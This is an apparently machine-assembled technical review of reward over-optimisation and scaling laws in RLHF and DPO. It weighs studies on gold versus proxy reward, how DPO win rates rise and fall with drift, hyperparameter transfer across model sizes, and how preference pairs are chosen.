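Under this formula, overshooting the peak loses more of the gain than stopping short of it by the same factor, so it is better to stop early if the peak is uncertain. Stopping at half the value of *d* at which the gain peaks (a quarter of the KL divergence) still gives 85% of the best possible gain. Going on to twice the peak value gives only 61%, and at about 2.7 times the peak value the whole gain is gone.

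### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

More preference data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons reached a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same data lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, *a* and *b* varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data.

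They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner.

At any given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to the RLHF objective raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. For the gold reward, the penalty acted much like ending the run early, because it only made the policy stop drifting from its starting point sooner. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

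All of these results depend on a gold reward model used in place of human judges. Its labels had no noise, and it had the same architecture as the proxy models, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. The measurements also leave out any gap between the gold reward and what people want. The researchers saw similar-looking curves in one other setting, WebGPT, in which a model answers questions using web pages.

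### A formula for preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data in September 2026. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the largest KL divergence the developer allows, they argue that the best achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The argument treats optimisation as picking the best response from a random sample. Suppose the gold rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. For large *N*, the average for the best of *N* draws is close to √(2 log *N*).

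Two things limit the size of the sample. Picking the best of *N* responses uses about log *N* nats, so a budget of *K* nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and the developer has no information about the others, so even perfect use of the data can't beat the best of 2*M*. The smaller limit determines the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove this upper bound and also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even with noisy labels.

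When data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the gain by about 12% (a factor of √(5/4)), and the next tenfold increase in data adds just under 10%. When the KL budget is the limit, more data does not increase the gain. The formula also suggests letting the policy drift by about log *M* nats, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 comparisons. The bound is flat beyond that point, so it does not predict how far quality falls if optimisation continues.

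To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also reweighted the same responses by their proxy scores to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

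A curve in √(log *M*) fitted well. Its R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, was between 0.970 and 0.992 with clean labels, and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy labels, which were tested on the two smaller proxies. Curves in *M* and √*M* fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy. But for that proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well as √(log *M*), with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment is convincing evidence that returns to data diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but weaker evidence for the square root. The fitted curves also include a constant that the theory lacks, so the 12% comes from the pure formula and not from the measurements.

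Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and 100,000 comparisons spread over 100,000 prompts might give different results.

The largest sample, 8,192 responses, corresponds to a KL of only about 8 nats. Taken literally, the formula implies that the KL limit takes over at about 3,000 comparisons, but the gain kept rising up to 300,000. The effective amount of data must therefore be smaller than *M*. The theory allows for this, because a comparison made for one prompt may be of little use for another, but the experiment did not measure how much smaller the effective amount is.

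Both methods in these tests choose among responses that the starting model had already written, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning and DPO change the model itself, and can make it write things it would almost never have written before.

### Larger reward models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from an online forum, with users' votes as labels. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. On tests with a correct answer, such as maths and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, the 7-billion one improved on only some tests, and the smallest improved on none. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size.

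Style partly explains the missing trend on subjective tests. The models relied less on length as their size and training data increased, but some judges still favoured longer answers. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of the subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The judge mattered too. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, a similar test whose judge looks for concise answers, results improved until 10 million pairs. The missing trend is a serious gap because RLHF usually targets subjective preferences.

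*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a cleaner scaling law. Across five reward models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss was proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.0425 (R² = 0.989), so doubling the size cut the loss by about 3%. This is the loss on a pretraining task in which the model learns to tell apart responses from different policies, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. The paper's reward models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but policies trained with the larger one scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

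A judge that is more accurate on held-out pairs can even produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a separate judge labels fresh responses. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs than judges that answered at once, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it preferred the policies from the quick judges only 42 times, which is too close to half to show which policies were better.

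Judge size had a clearer effect. Among the judges that answered immediately, each doubling in size went with about 136 more Elo points for the policy, enough to win about 69% of comparisons against the lower-rated policy. The formula behind this number accounts for 95% of the variation across 16 settings, but Raychev and colleagues present it as a description of their runs, not a prediction for larger judges.

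### Larger policies and more prompts

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of RLHF as a whole. It used models of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters and emphasised maths, coding and science. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before RLHF, 52.3 after RLHF with a 9-billion reward model, and 53.5 with a 32-billion one. On AlignBench, which measures the quality of general chat, the smaller reward model gave the better result.

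With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the gain from RLHF shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling. The term may be too strong, because a larger model starts with higher scores and has less room to improve. The pattern does fit the 2022 experiments, where the 6-billion-parameter policy made a smaller gain. But the gain doesn't always shrink as the policy grows. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which used a 72-billion-parameter reward model, policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 18 and 19 points on Arena-Hard. They also lost 21 and 12 points on a test of following instructions exactly, so whether RLHF raises or lowers a score depends on the benchmark.

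Adding prompts to the reinforcement learning stage helped little. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000, and although the proxy reward rose throughout training, scores on most reasoning tests levelled off early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts in training rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. Adding data for the reward model was more useful. In a test on maths problems, Hou and colleagues found that the reward model improved almost linearly as they added new questions, and that new questions helped more than extra answers to old ones.

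Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has better resource scaling laws. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate as computing power grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such fits predict maths results reliably up to about twice the computing power used for the fit, and coding and planning results less reliably. These experiments measure the share of problems solved, so their results don't carry over to RLHF with a learned reward.

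### How predictable RLHF is

The over-optimisation curve is the best-supported part of the claim that RLHF scales predictably. For a given setup, gold reward rises and then falls smoothly with drift, and the size of the reward model shifts the curve in a regular way. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support than the one for best-of-n sampling, and both depend on a synthetic judge. There is also good evidence that larger reward models are more accurate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found steady gains from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for two kinds of judge.

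Nobody has established a comparable law linking the quality of the final policy to its size, the number of prompts or the amount of human preference data. We can therefore test whether DPO follows RLHF's over-optimisation curve, but we have no RLHF law for how policy quality scales with these resources to compare it against.

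## Whether DPO follows the same over-optimisation curve

In the 2023 dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate dipped late in training, and the researchers left open whether over-optimisation was the cause. Rafailov and colleagues investigated the question on a larger scale in their 2024 NeurIPS paper. They trained dozens of models with different limits on drift, plotted win rate against *d*, and fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. They have good evidence that DPO's quality rises and then falls, and experiments on newer models support this, but the evidence for that particular formula is much weaker.

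### Sixty-three training runs

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 pairs of summaries. The policies were open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on the same dataset, each policy trained on the pairs for one epoch, so no pair came up twice.

The researchers compared three loss functions. All three depend on βm, the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

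| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of widening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | always lowers the loss |
| Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) | (βm − 1)² | lowers the loss up to a gap of 1, then raises it |
| Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βm) | lowers the loss up to a gap of 1, then has no effect |

The researchers trained each combination of loss and model size with seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. They tested each policy at four checkpoints during its run and again at the end. In each test, the policy summarised 256 posts kept out of training, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with human-written ones from the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because model judges can favour one based on its position.

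### The rise and fall

With all three losses, win rate first rose and then fell as the policy drifted further from the reference model. Runs with a small β, which constrained the policy less, drifted furthest and ended up past the peak.

Most of the loosely constrained runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs. After that, the KL divergence kept rising and the win rate fell. The two smaller models behaved similarly. The best checkpoint, at about 180 training steps, came soon after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could have been noticeably earlier or later.

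The decline began within the first pass, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain it. The policy may still have picked up accidental features of the pairs it had seen. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the way DPO can shift probability onto responses that are absent from its data.

They also repeated the analysis using reversed KL divergence to measure drift. KL divergence normally averages over the policy's responses. The reversed version averages over the reference model's responses, and it grows when the policy makes them less likely. The reference model had learned to imitate the dataset's preferred summaries, so the average fall in their log-probability is a rough estimate of the reversed divergence. Win rate again rose and then fell as the square root of this estimate increased. The probability of the preferred summaries was therefore already falling while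 the policy was improving, so such a fall is not by itself a sign of damage.

To check that the pattern wasn't specific to Pythia or to summaries, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used only DPO and SLiC, and both showed similar over-optimisation. This check changed the model family and the task together. It supports the rise and fall, but it can't show the effect of size because it used only one model size.

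### Smaller models and the IPO loss

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate was lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did far better, and the largest was the least prone to over-optimisation.

In RLHF, the peak depended on the size of the reward model and hardly at all on the size of the policy. A DPO model is both policy and reward model, so its size could matter for the same reason. The Pythia runs are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the policy and reward model can't be scaled separately and larger models also start out writing better summaries.

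IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. These results are hard to compare because β means something different in each loss. IPO aims for a reward gap of exactly 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO trains on labels that name one winner, and its loss keeps pushing the predicted preference for each pair towards 100%. The same β therefore allows a stronger push away from the starting policy in DPO. Because IPO stayed closer to that policy, the results don't show how it would perform at greater drift. Comparing the methods at equal drift would be a fairer test of whether IPO has an advantage.

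SLiC's loss stops widening the gap once it reaches 1, yet SLiC behaved much like DPO, possibly because few pairs reach that gap when β is small. At β = 0.01, for instance, a gap of 1 requires a margin of 100.

### Win rate in place of gold reward

Rafailov and colleagues used the RLHF formula, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward. Win rate is easier to interpret than a reward score, but it is bounded between 0% and 100% and flattens near either end. Under the Bradley–Terry model, increasing a policy's lead over the human summaries from 0 to 1 point of reward adds 23 percentage points to its win rate, while going from 2 to 3 points adds only 7. A hump in gold reward can therefore look much flatter as a win rate.

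The peak can also come at a different point in training depending on whether it is measured by gold reward or win rate. Suppose that at one checkpoint every summary leads by 0.5 points of gold reward, which gives a win rate of 62%. After more training, nine summaries in ten lead by 1 point, and the tenth is gibberish that trails by 8. The average lead has fallen to 0.1 points, so the policy is past its peak in gold reward, even though its win rate has risen to 66%.

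A smaller problem occurs at the start of the curve, where the RLHF formula equals zero. A newly fine-tuned model already beats some of the human summaries, so a formula for win rate needs an added constant. The formula printed in the 2024 paper doesn't include one.

The peak might also fall elsewhere with a different judge, or with the same judge given different instructions, just as new instructions changed whether DPO or PPO won in 2023.

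### How far the data support the formula

Rafailov and colleagues report that the RLHF formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The quadratic is a weak comparison because it is nearly flat in *d* at the start, whereas DPO's early gains are steep. The RLHF formula's better fit is good evidence that *d* is a more natural scale than KL divergence itself.

The researchers acknowledge that a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, d(a − bd), is also a quadratic in *d*, so the DPO results don't clearly favour one of their formulas over the other, although the two are meant to describe different methods of optimisation.

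Two made-up curves show why the choice is so hard. The first uses the RLHF form with a starting win rate of 30%, and the second is a quadratic chosen to match it for *d* between 2 and 8:

$$W_1(d) = 30 + d\,(13 - 5\log d), \qquad W_2(d) = 40.3 + 5.6\,d - 0.54\,d^2$$

| *d* | KL (nats) | RLHF form (%) | Quadratic in *d* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
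| 6 | 36 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| 12 | 144 | 36.9 | 29.7 |
| 15 | 225 | 21.9 | 2.8 |

Between 4 and 64 nats, the curves are never more than about 0.3 percentage points apart. This is much smaller than the margin of error for a win rate near 50% measured on 256 prompts, which is about 6 points either way. Even a quadratic that also starts at 30%, like the best-of-n formula, can stay within about 3 points of the RLHF form over this range. The curves separate quickly outside this range, but neither can be right for very large drifts, since both give negative win rates at *d* = 20.

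Each fitted curve used about 35 points, from seven values of β with five checkpoints each. Pooling these points assumes that quality depends only on drift, so that a run with a small β stopped early is as good as a run with a larger β that reaches the same *d* later. Gao and colleagues found something close to this in RLHF, where the KL penalty acted much like stopping early, but it is an extra assumption for DPO. Each combination of settings also ran only once, for lack of computing power, so the results have no error bars and we can't tell how much a curve would move with a different random seed.

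Gao and colleagues also checked their formulas against results beyond the range used for fitting. Rafailov and colleagues report how closely the curve follows the points it was fitted to. Most smooth, hump-shaped curves with two or three adjustable parameters will do well on that measure.

The trend in the RLHF coefficients came from reward models spanning a thousandfold range of sizes, while the three Pythia models span only a sevenfold range. A straight line has two parameters, so three models leave only one to test the fit, and more complicated trends can't be tested at all. The 2024 study shows that model size affects over-optimisation, but it doesn't give a formula for predicting a larger model's curve.

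### Longer summaries

People often prefer longer answers, and earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates this bias. If the policy improved at first because its summaries got better, then declined because they kept getting longer, correcting for length should remove the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalises length on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rate still rose and then fell, so the policy must have been exploiting something besides length. They suggest the correction may even have made over-optimisation worse.

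The researchers also measured how closely the implicit reward follows length. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled summaries for held-out posts and fitted a straight line predicting the log-ratio from the number of tokens. Length accounted for a much larger share of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. For every size, the share was also larger when the policy had little room to drift. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to drift, relies on simple features like length.

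Some of this correlation arises because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on text the policy writes itself, each token adds a positive amount on average. If the average is 0.05 nats, a 50-token summary will have a log-ratio of about 2.5 and a 100-token summary about 5, even if the policy has no preference for long summaries. The difference between model sizes is more informative than the correlation itself.

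The effect of drift also makes length an unlikely explanation for the fall in quality. Length influenced the implicit reward most when drift was small, but quality fell when drift was large.

### Loss and accuracy don't reveal the peak

A developer would like to find the peak without having a judge compare thousands of responses. The loss and the accuracy, meaning the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, are easy to measure during training, but neither was much help in the Pythia runs. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and the relation disappeared among IPO models of the same size. The results for the loss were similar.

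A much larger set of experiments also found that loss is a poor guide to benchmark performance. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. They then checked whether the runs with the lowest loss on held-out pairs also did best on eleven benchmarks. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.18 for chat benchmarks and 0.10 for tests of fixed skills such as maths and common sense. Choosing the run with the lowest loss gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst available. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat results of all.

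DPO losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable, which could have hidden a real relation between loss and overall benchmark scores. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared runs with the same β. The correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model, so a lower loss went with better results for some models and worse results for others.

In pretraining, a lower loss usually means a better model. This is less reliable in DPO, so a developer has to sample responses and have them judged to find the point in a run where the model is best.

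### Experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole 2024 study, with several model sizes, many values of β and fitted curves, on larger or newer models. Smaller experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of it.

The closest study is *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task for two epochs, at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the modified versions they tried reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as drift increased.

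In the Pythia runs, people labelled the summaries and GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's judgements differ from the annotators', a policy that fits the annotators' preferences more closely could lose win rate without getting worse by their standards. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one gold reward model, with 8 billion parameters, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Performance under DPO still declined, so the decline doesn't require a mismatch between annotators and judge.

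They also drew the RLHF formula through their results, but didn't report how it compared with a quadratic in *d*. They were promoting a modified loss and used standard DPO as a baseline, so their results are better evidence that the hump exists than of its exact shape.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The win rate against the starting model again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, so the policy was getting better at ranking other models' responses while its own responses got worse. In a comparison run that used a reinforcement learning method with a separate reward model, the win rate didn't fall over the range tested.

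Both later studies sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, while Rafailov and colleagues used 1.0. A higher temperature produces unlikely responses more often, so a drifted policy that puts a little probability on nonsense will look worse. The decline also appears at 0.7, which suggests that very random sampling isn't the only cause.

With good settings, the win rate can fall very little after its peak. In one DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare training costs, it peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. A developer who tunes β and the learning rate carefully may hardly notice over-optimisation that a looser constraint would expose.

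Other recent results add less evidence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots DPO's performance against KL divergence on Anthropic's data for four values of β, too few to test a formula. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TL;DR for four epochs and found DPO more prone to over-optimisation than their own loss. Some papers now treat the hump as established. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, mention it in their work on reward models, but they cite the 2024 study and don't test DPO themselves.

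### What a shared curve can establish

Hump-shaped curves are common because they appear whenever the benefits of training level off while some kind of damage keeps growing. In RLHF, the damage comes from errors in a separate reward model. A DPO policy could follow a similar curve because its implicit reward is wrong about unfamiliar responses, because it has learned quirks of its training pairs, or because large updates have made its writing less fluent. The formula does not distinguish between these causes.

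Researchers disagree about the cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimisation in DPO is overfitting to the training set, a separate problem from the exploitation of a reward model. But if ordinary overfitting were the only cause, accuracy on held-out pairs should fall along with the win rate, and in He and colleagues' experiment it rose. This suggests a failure on the policy's own responses, though the result comes from only one model and one dataset.

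A DPO policy eventually gets worse as it drifts further from the reference model, sometimes well before the end of the first epoch, and the training loss is not a reliable warning sign. This matters for anyone training a model, whatever the cause and whether the RLHF formula or a quadratic describes the curve better.

The choice of formula affects predictions. A convincing test would be to fit the curve to several small policies, use the trend in the coefficients to predict where a larger policy will peak, and then train that policy. The test would also need runs that drift far enough for the formulas to give different predictions, and enough prompts and random seeds to measure the difference.

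## What larger models and more preference data do for DPO

Nobody has published a resource scaling law for DPO. More data often helps, but the gain depends on the training settings, the prompts and how the developer picks the two responses in each pair. Good training settings also change with model size, so the effect of size alone is hard to measure.

### Five sizes of one model

The three Pythia models were too few to establish a trend with size. Mahadik and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3. After SFT, they trained each model for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs, trying 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β per size. Four of the eleven benchmarks used language models to judge chat responses, and the other seven tested fixed skills.

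For the 4-billion-parameter model, the choice of settings mattered more than DPO itself. The best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, enough for the best model to win 84% of comparisons with the worst. The gain from SFT to DPO was 176 points, equivalent to a 73% win rate, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. Comparing a well-tuned small model with a badly tuned large one could therefore make DPO seem to get worse with size.

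The researchers rescaled every benchmark score relative to the average for that model size. Rescaling puts different benchmarks on one footing but removes the differences between sizes, so the combined scores can't show how much a larger model gains. They do show how the best learning rate changes:

| Parameters | Best for chat | Best for fixed skills | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8* | 4 | 4 |
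| 1.7 billion | 4 | 8* | 8* |
| 4 billion | 0.4* | 2 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 0.4* | 4* | 1 |
| 14 billion | 0.4 | 4* | 0.4 |

The learning rates are in millionths. An asterisk marks a value at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it.

The best overall learning rate doubles between the two smallest models, then falls to a twentieth of its peak as the models get larger. One likely reason for the fall, which the experiments did not test, is that AdamW moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. A larger network adds up more of these small changes, so the same rate alters its output more. But the best rate also depends on how far the policy can usefully move, which varies with the starting model and the benchmark. For fixed skills, the 14-billion-parameter model did best at the same rate as the smallest one.

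The early rise could also be noise. Each setting ran only once, and neighbouring rates in the main grid differ by a factor of two. At 0.6 billion parameters, two judge models ranked the settings' chat results differently (a rank correlation of −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 for the larger models). Mahadik and colleagues present their fitted trend only as a description of these five models.

### Settings that stop working on another model

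Developers often tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with nine settings shared by all model sizes. The best overall setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the worst result of the nine on the 4-billion one. Copying from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a much bigger jump, gave a result only 29% of the way from the best to the worst. That figure was 78% for copying from 4 to 14 billion and 25% for copying from 14 to 4 billion.

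Changing the data affected the ranking of settings just as much. The researchers repeated the nine settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on the original data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. At every size, the highest learning rate tested gave the best overall result on UltraFeedback.

The amount of data may explain part of this. A pass over UltraFeedback took 469 training steps, compared with 2,031 for the original dataset, and a policy trained for fewer steps needs larger ones to move the same distance. Adding data without retuning the learning rate therefore changes both how much the model can learn and how far it moves along the over-optimisation curve.

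*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open recipe of that name, gives a similar example with a 70-billion-parameter model. On one mix of preference pairs, the model averaged 72.7 on the benchmarks at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. On another mix, the lower rate scored higher, at 74.4 compared with 71.1.

Short trial runs on the target model are a better way to choose settings than copying them from a different model. In the Qwen3 runs, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

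### Why the loss cannot be the scaled quantity

In pretraining, researchers fit scaling laws to the loss on held-out text. All the models predict the same text, so their losses can be compared across model sizes.

The DPO loss has no such common scale. It measures each policy against its own reference model, so models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters both start at a loss of 0.69, even if the larger one writes far better responses. During training, the loss shows how well the policy's changes match the preference labels, not how good its responses are. It also depends on β.

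In the Qwen3 runs, lower loss was a poor predictor of chat quality, even among models of the same size. The average rank correlation between lower loss and better chat results ranged from −0.19 to 0.50, depending on the size.

In a preliminary experiment, Mahadik and colleagues searched directly for the lowest held-out loss, with 20 trials per model size. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trial with the lowest loss ranked 16th out of 18 on chat. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it ranked 16th out of 19 on chat but first on fixed skills.

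The share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly was a good guide to the learning rate only for the two smallest models. With β held fixed, it ordered their learning rates almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations for the three larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. Because the result on small models did not carry over to larger ones, a scaling law for DPO has to use the quality of sampled responses instead.

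### New prompts, extra pairs and repeated passes

The Tülu 3 paper trained DPO models on datasets of increasing size, with a different prompt for every pair. Scores on several benchmarks rose as the datasets grew, but the paper didn't fit a formula to the trend. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one, far fewer than the million in Lambert's count.

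Adding more prompts did not always help. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 62.3 to 61.6 when the developers added prompts that SFT had not used from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They left these roughly 83,000 pairs out of the smaller model's final dataset but kept them for the larger model. In a separate test with 100,000 prompts of each kind, new prompts gave slightly better results than prompts reused from SFT. Differences this small might disappear with a different random seed.

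Extra pairs for the same prompts were much less useful. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which makes six possible pairs. Using more of these pairs enlarged the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding any prompts. The average score hardly changed, and results on maths, reading comprehension and AlpacaEval fell slightly. A judge's scores for the four responses already determine all six comparisons, so the extra pairs contain little new information. Hou and colleagues similarly found that reward models improved more with new prompts than with extra responses to existing ones.

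Repeating the data was worse still at the same learning rate. The Tülu 3 developers used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so its β is not comparable with the usual one. One pass over UltraFeedback raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, but three passes lowered it to 53.4, below the SFT model's score. Three passes at a fifth of the learning rate gave 56.1, so at least part of the damage came from moving the policy too far.

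*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, varies the learning rate and the amount of preference data together. The best amount of data differed from task to task, so an average over many benchmarks can level off while some skills are still improving and others are already getting worse.

The Tülu 3 developers found little difference between the five language models they tried as judges, which ranged from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o. Each judge labelled the same responses to 10,000 prompts, and the resulting DPO models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. The choice of responses had a larger effect. Replacing UltraFeedback with the developers' own dataset added 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers suspect that the larger model gained more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's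 responses.

### Picking the rejected response from a larger sample

Sampling more responses per prompt can still help if the developer uses them to pick one better pair. A common method is to sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this with samples of up to several hundred responses.

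The standard method got worse beyond 20 samples per prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Training loss kept falling towards a floor over the same range, another case in which the loss improved while the win rate dropped.

To find the cause, the researchers drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, 84 in total. The chosen responses that worked best came from the top of the range, but the rejected responses that worked best were usually about two standard deviations below the mean rather than at the very bottom.

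A repeat with 400 samples per prompt gave these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which won 23.8% before DPO:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | 42.0 |
| Highest score | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| Highest score | 1 standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| Highest score | Mean | 48.2 |
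| Highest score | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |

Moderately bad responses therefore worked about equally well, and only the extremes did badly. If both responses are very good, they differ too little for the model to learn much. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring response fails because the gap in reward-model scores becomes so large that the loss stops providing a useful signal. But those scores are only used to select the pair and never enter the DPO loss. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is a rare failure, such as garbled text, that the model would almost never produce anyway.

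Their remedy is to use the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests this makes little difference. Win rates mostly rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly between 100 and 200.

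Going from 5 to 400 samples raised that model's win rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, which means that much of the gain is within the range of variation between implementations. The researchers kept the learning rate and β fixed for each starting model, but Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that each new dataset needs its own values.

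### Rejected responses from smaller models

Developers can build preference pairs more cheaply by having a larger model write the chosen response and a smaller model write the rejected one. No judge is needed because the developer assumes that the larger model's response is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that even pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model, because the model learns from the difference between them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same labelling rule to study the biases that come from using only two models.

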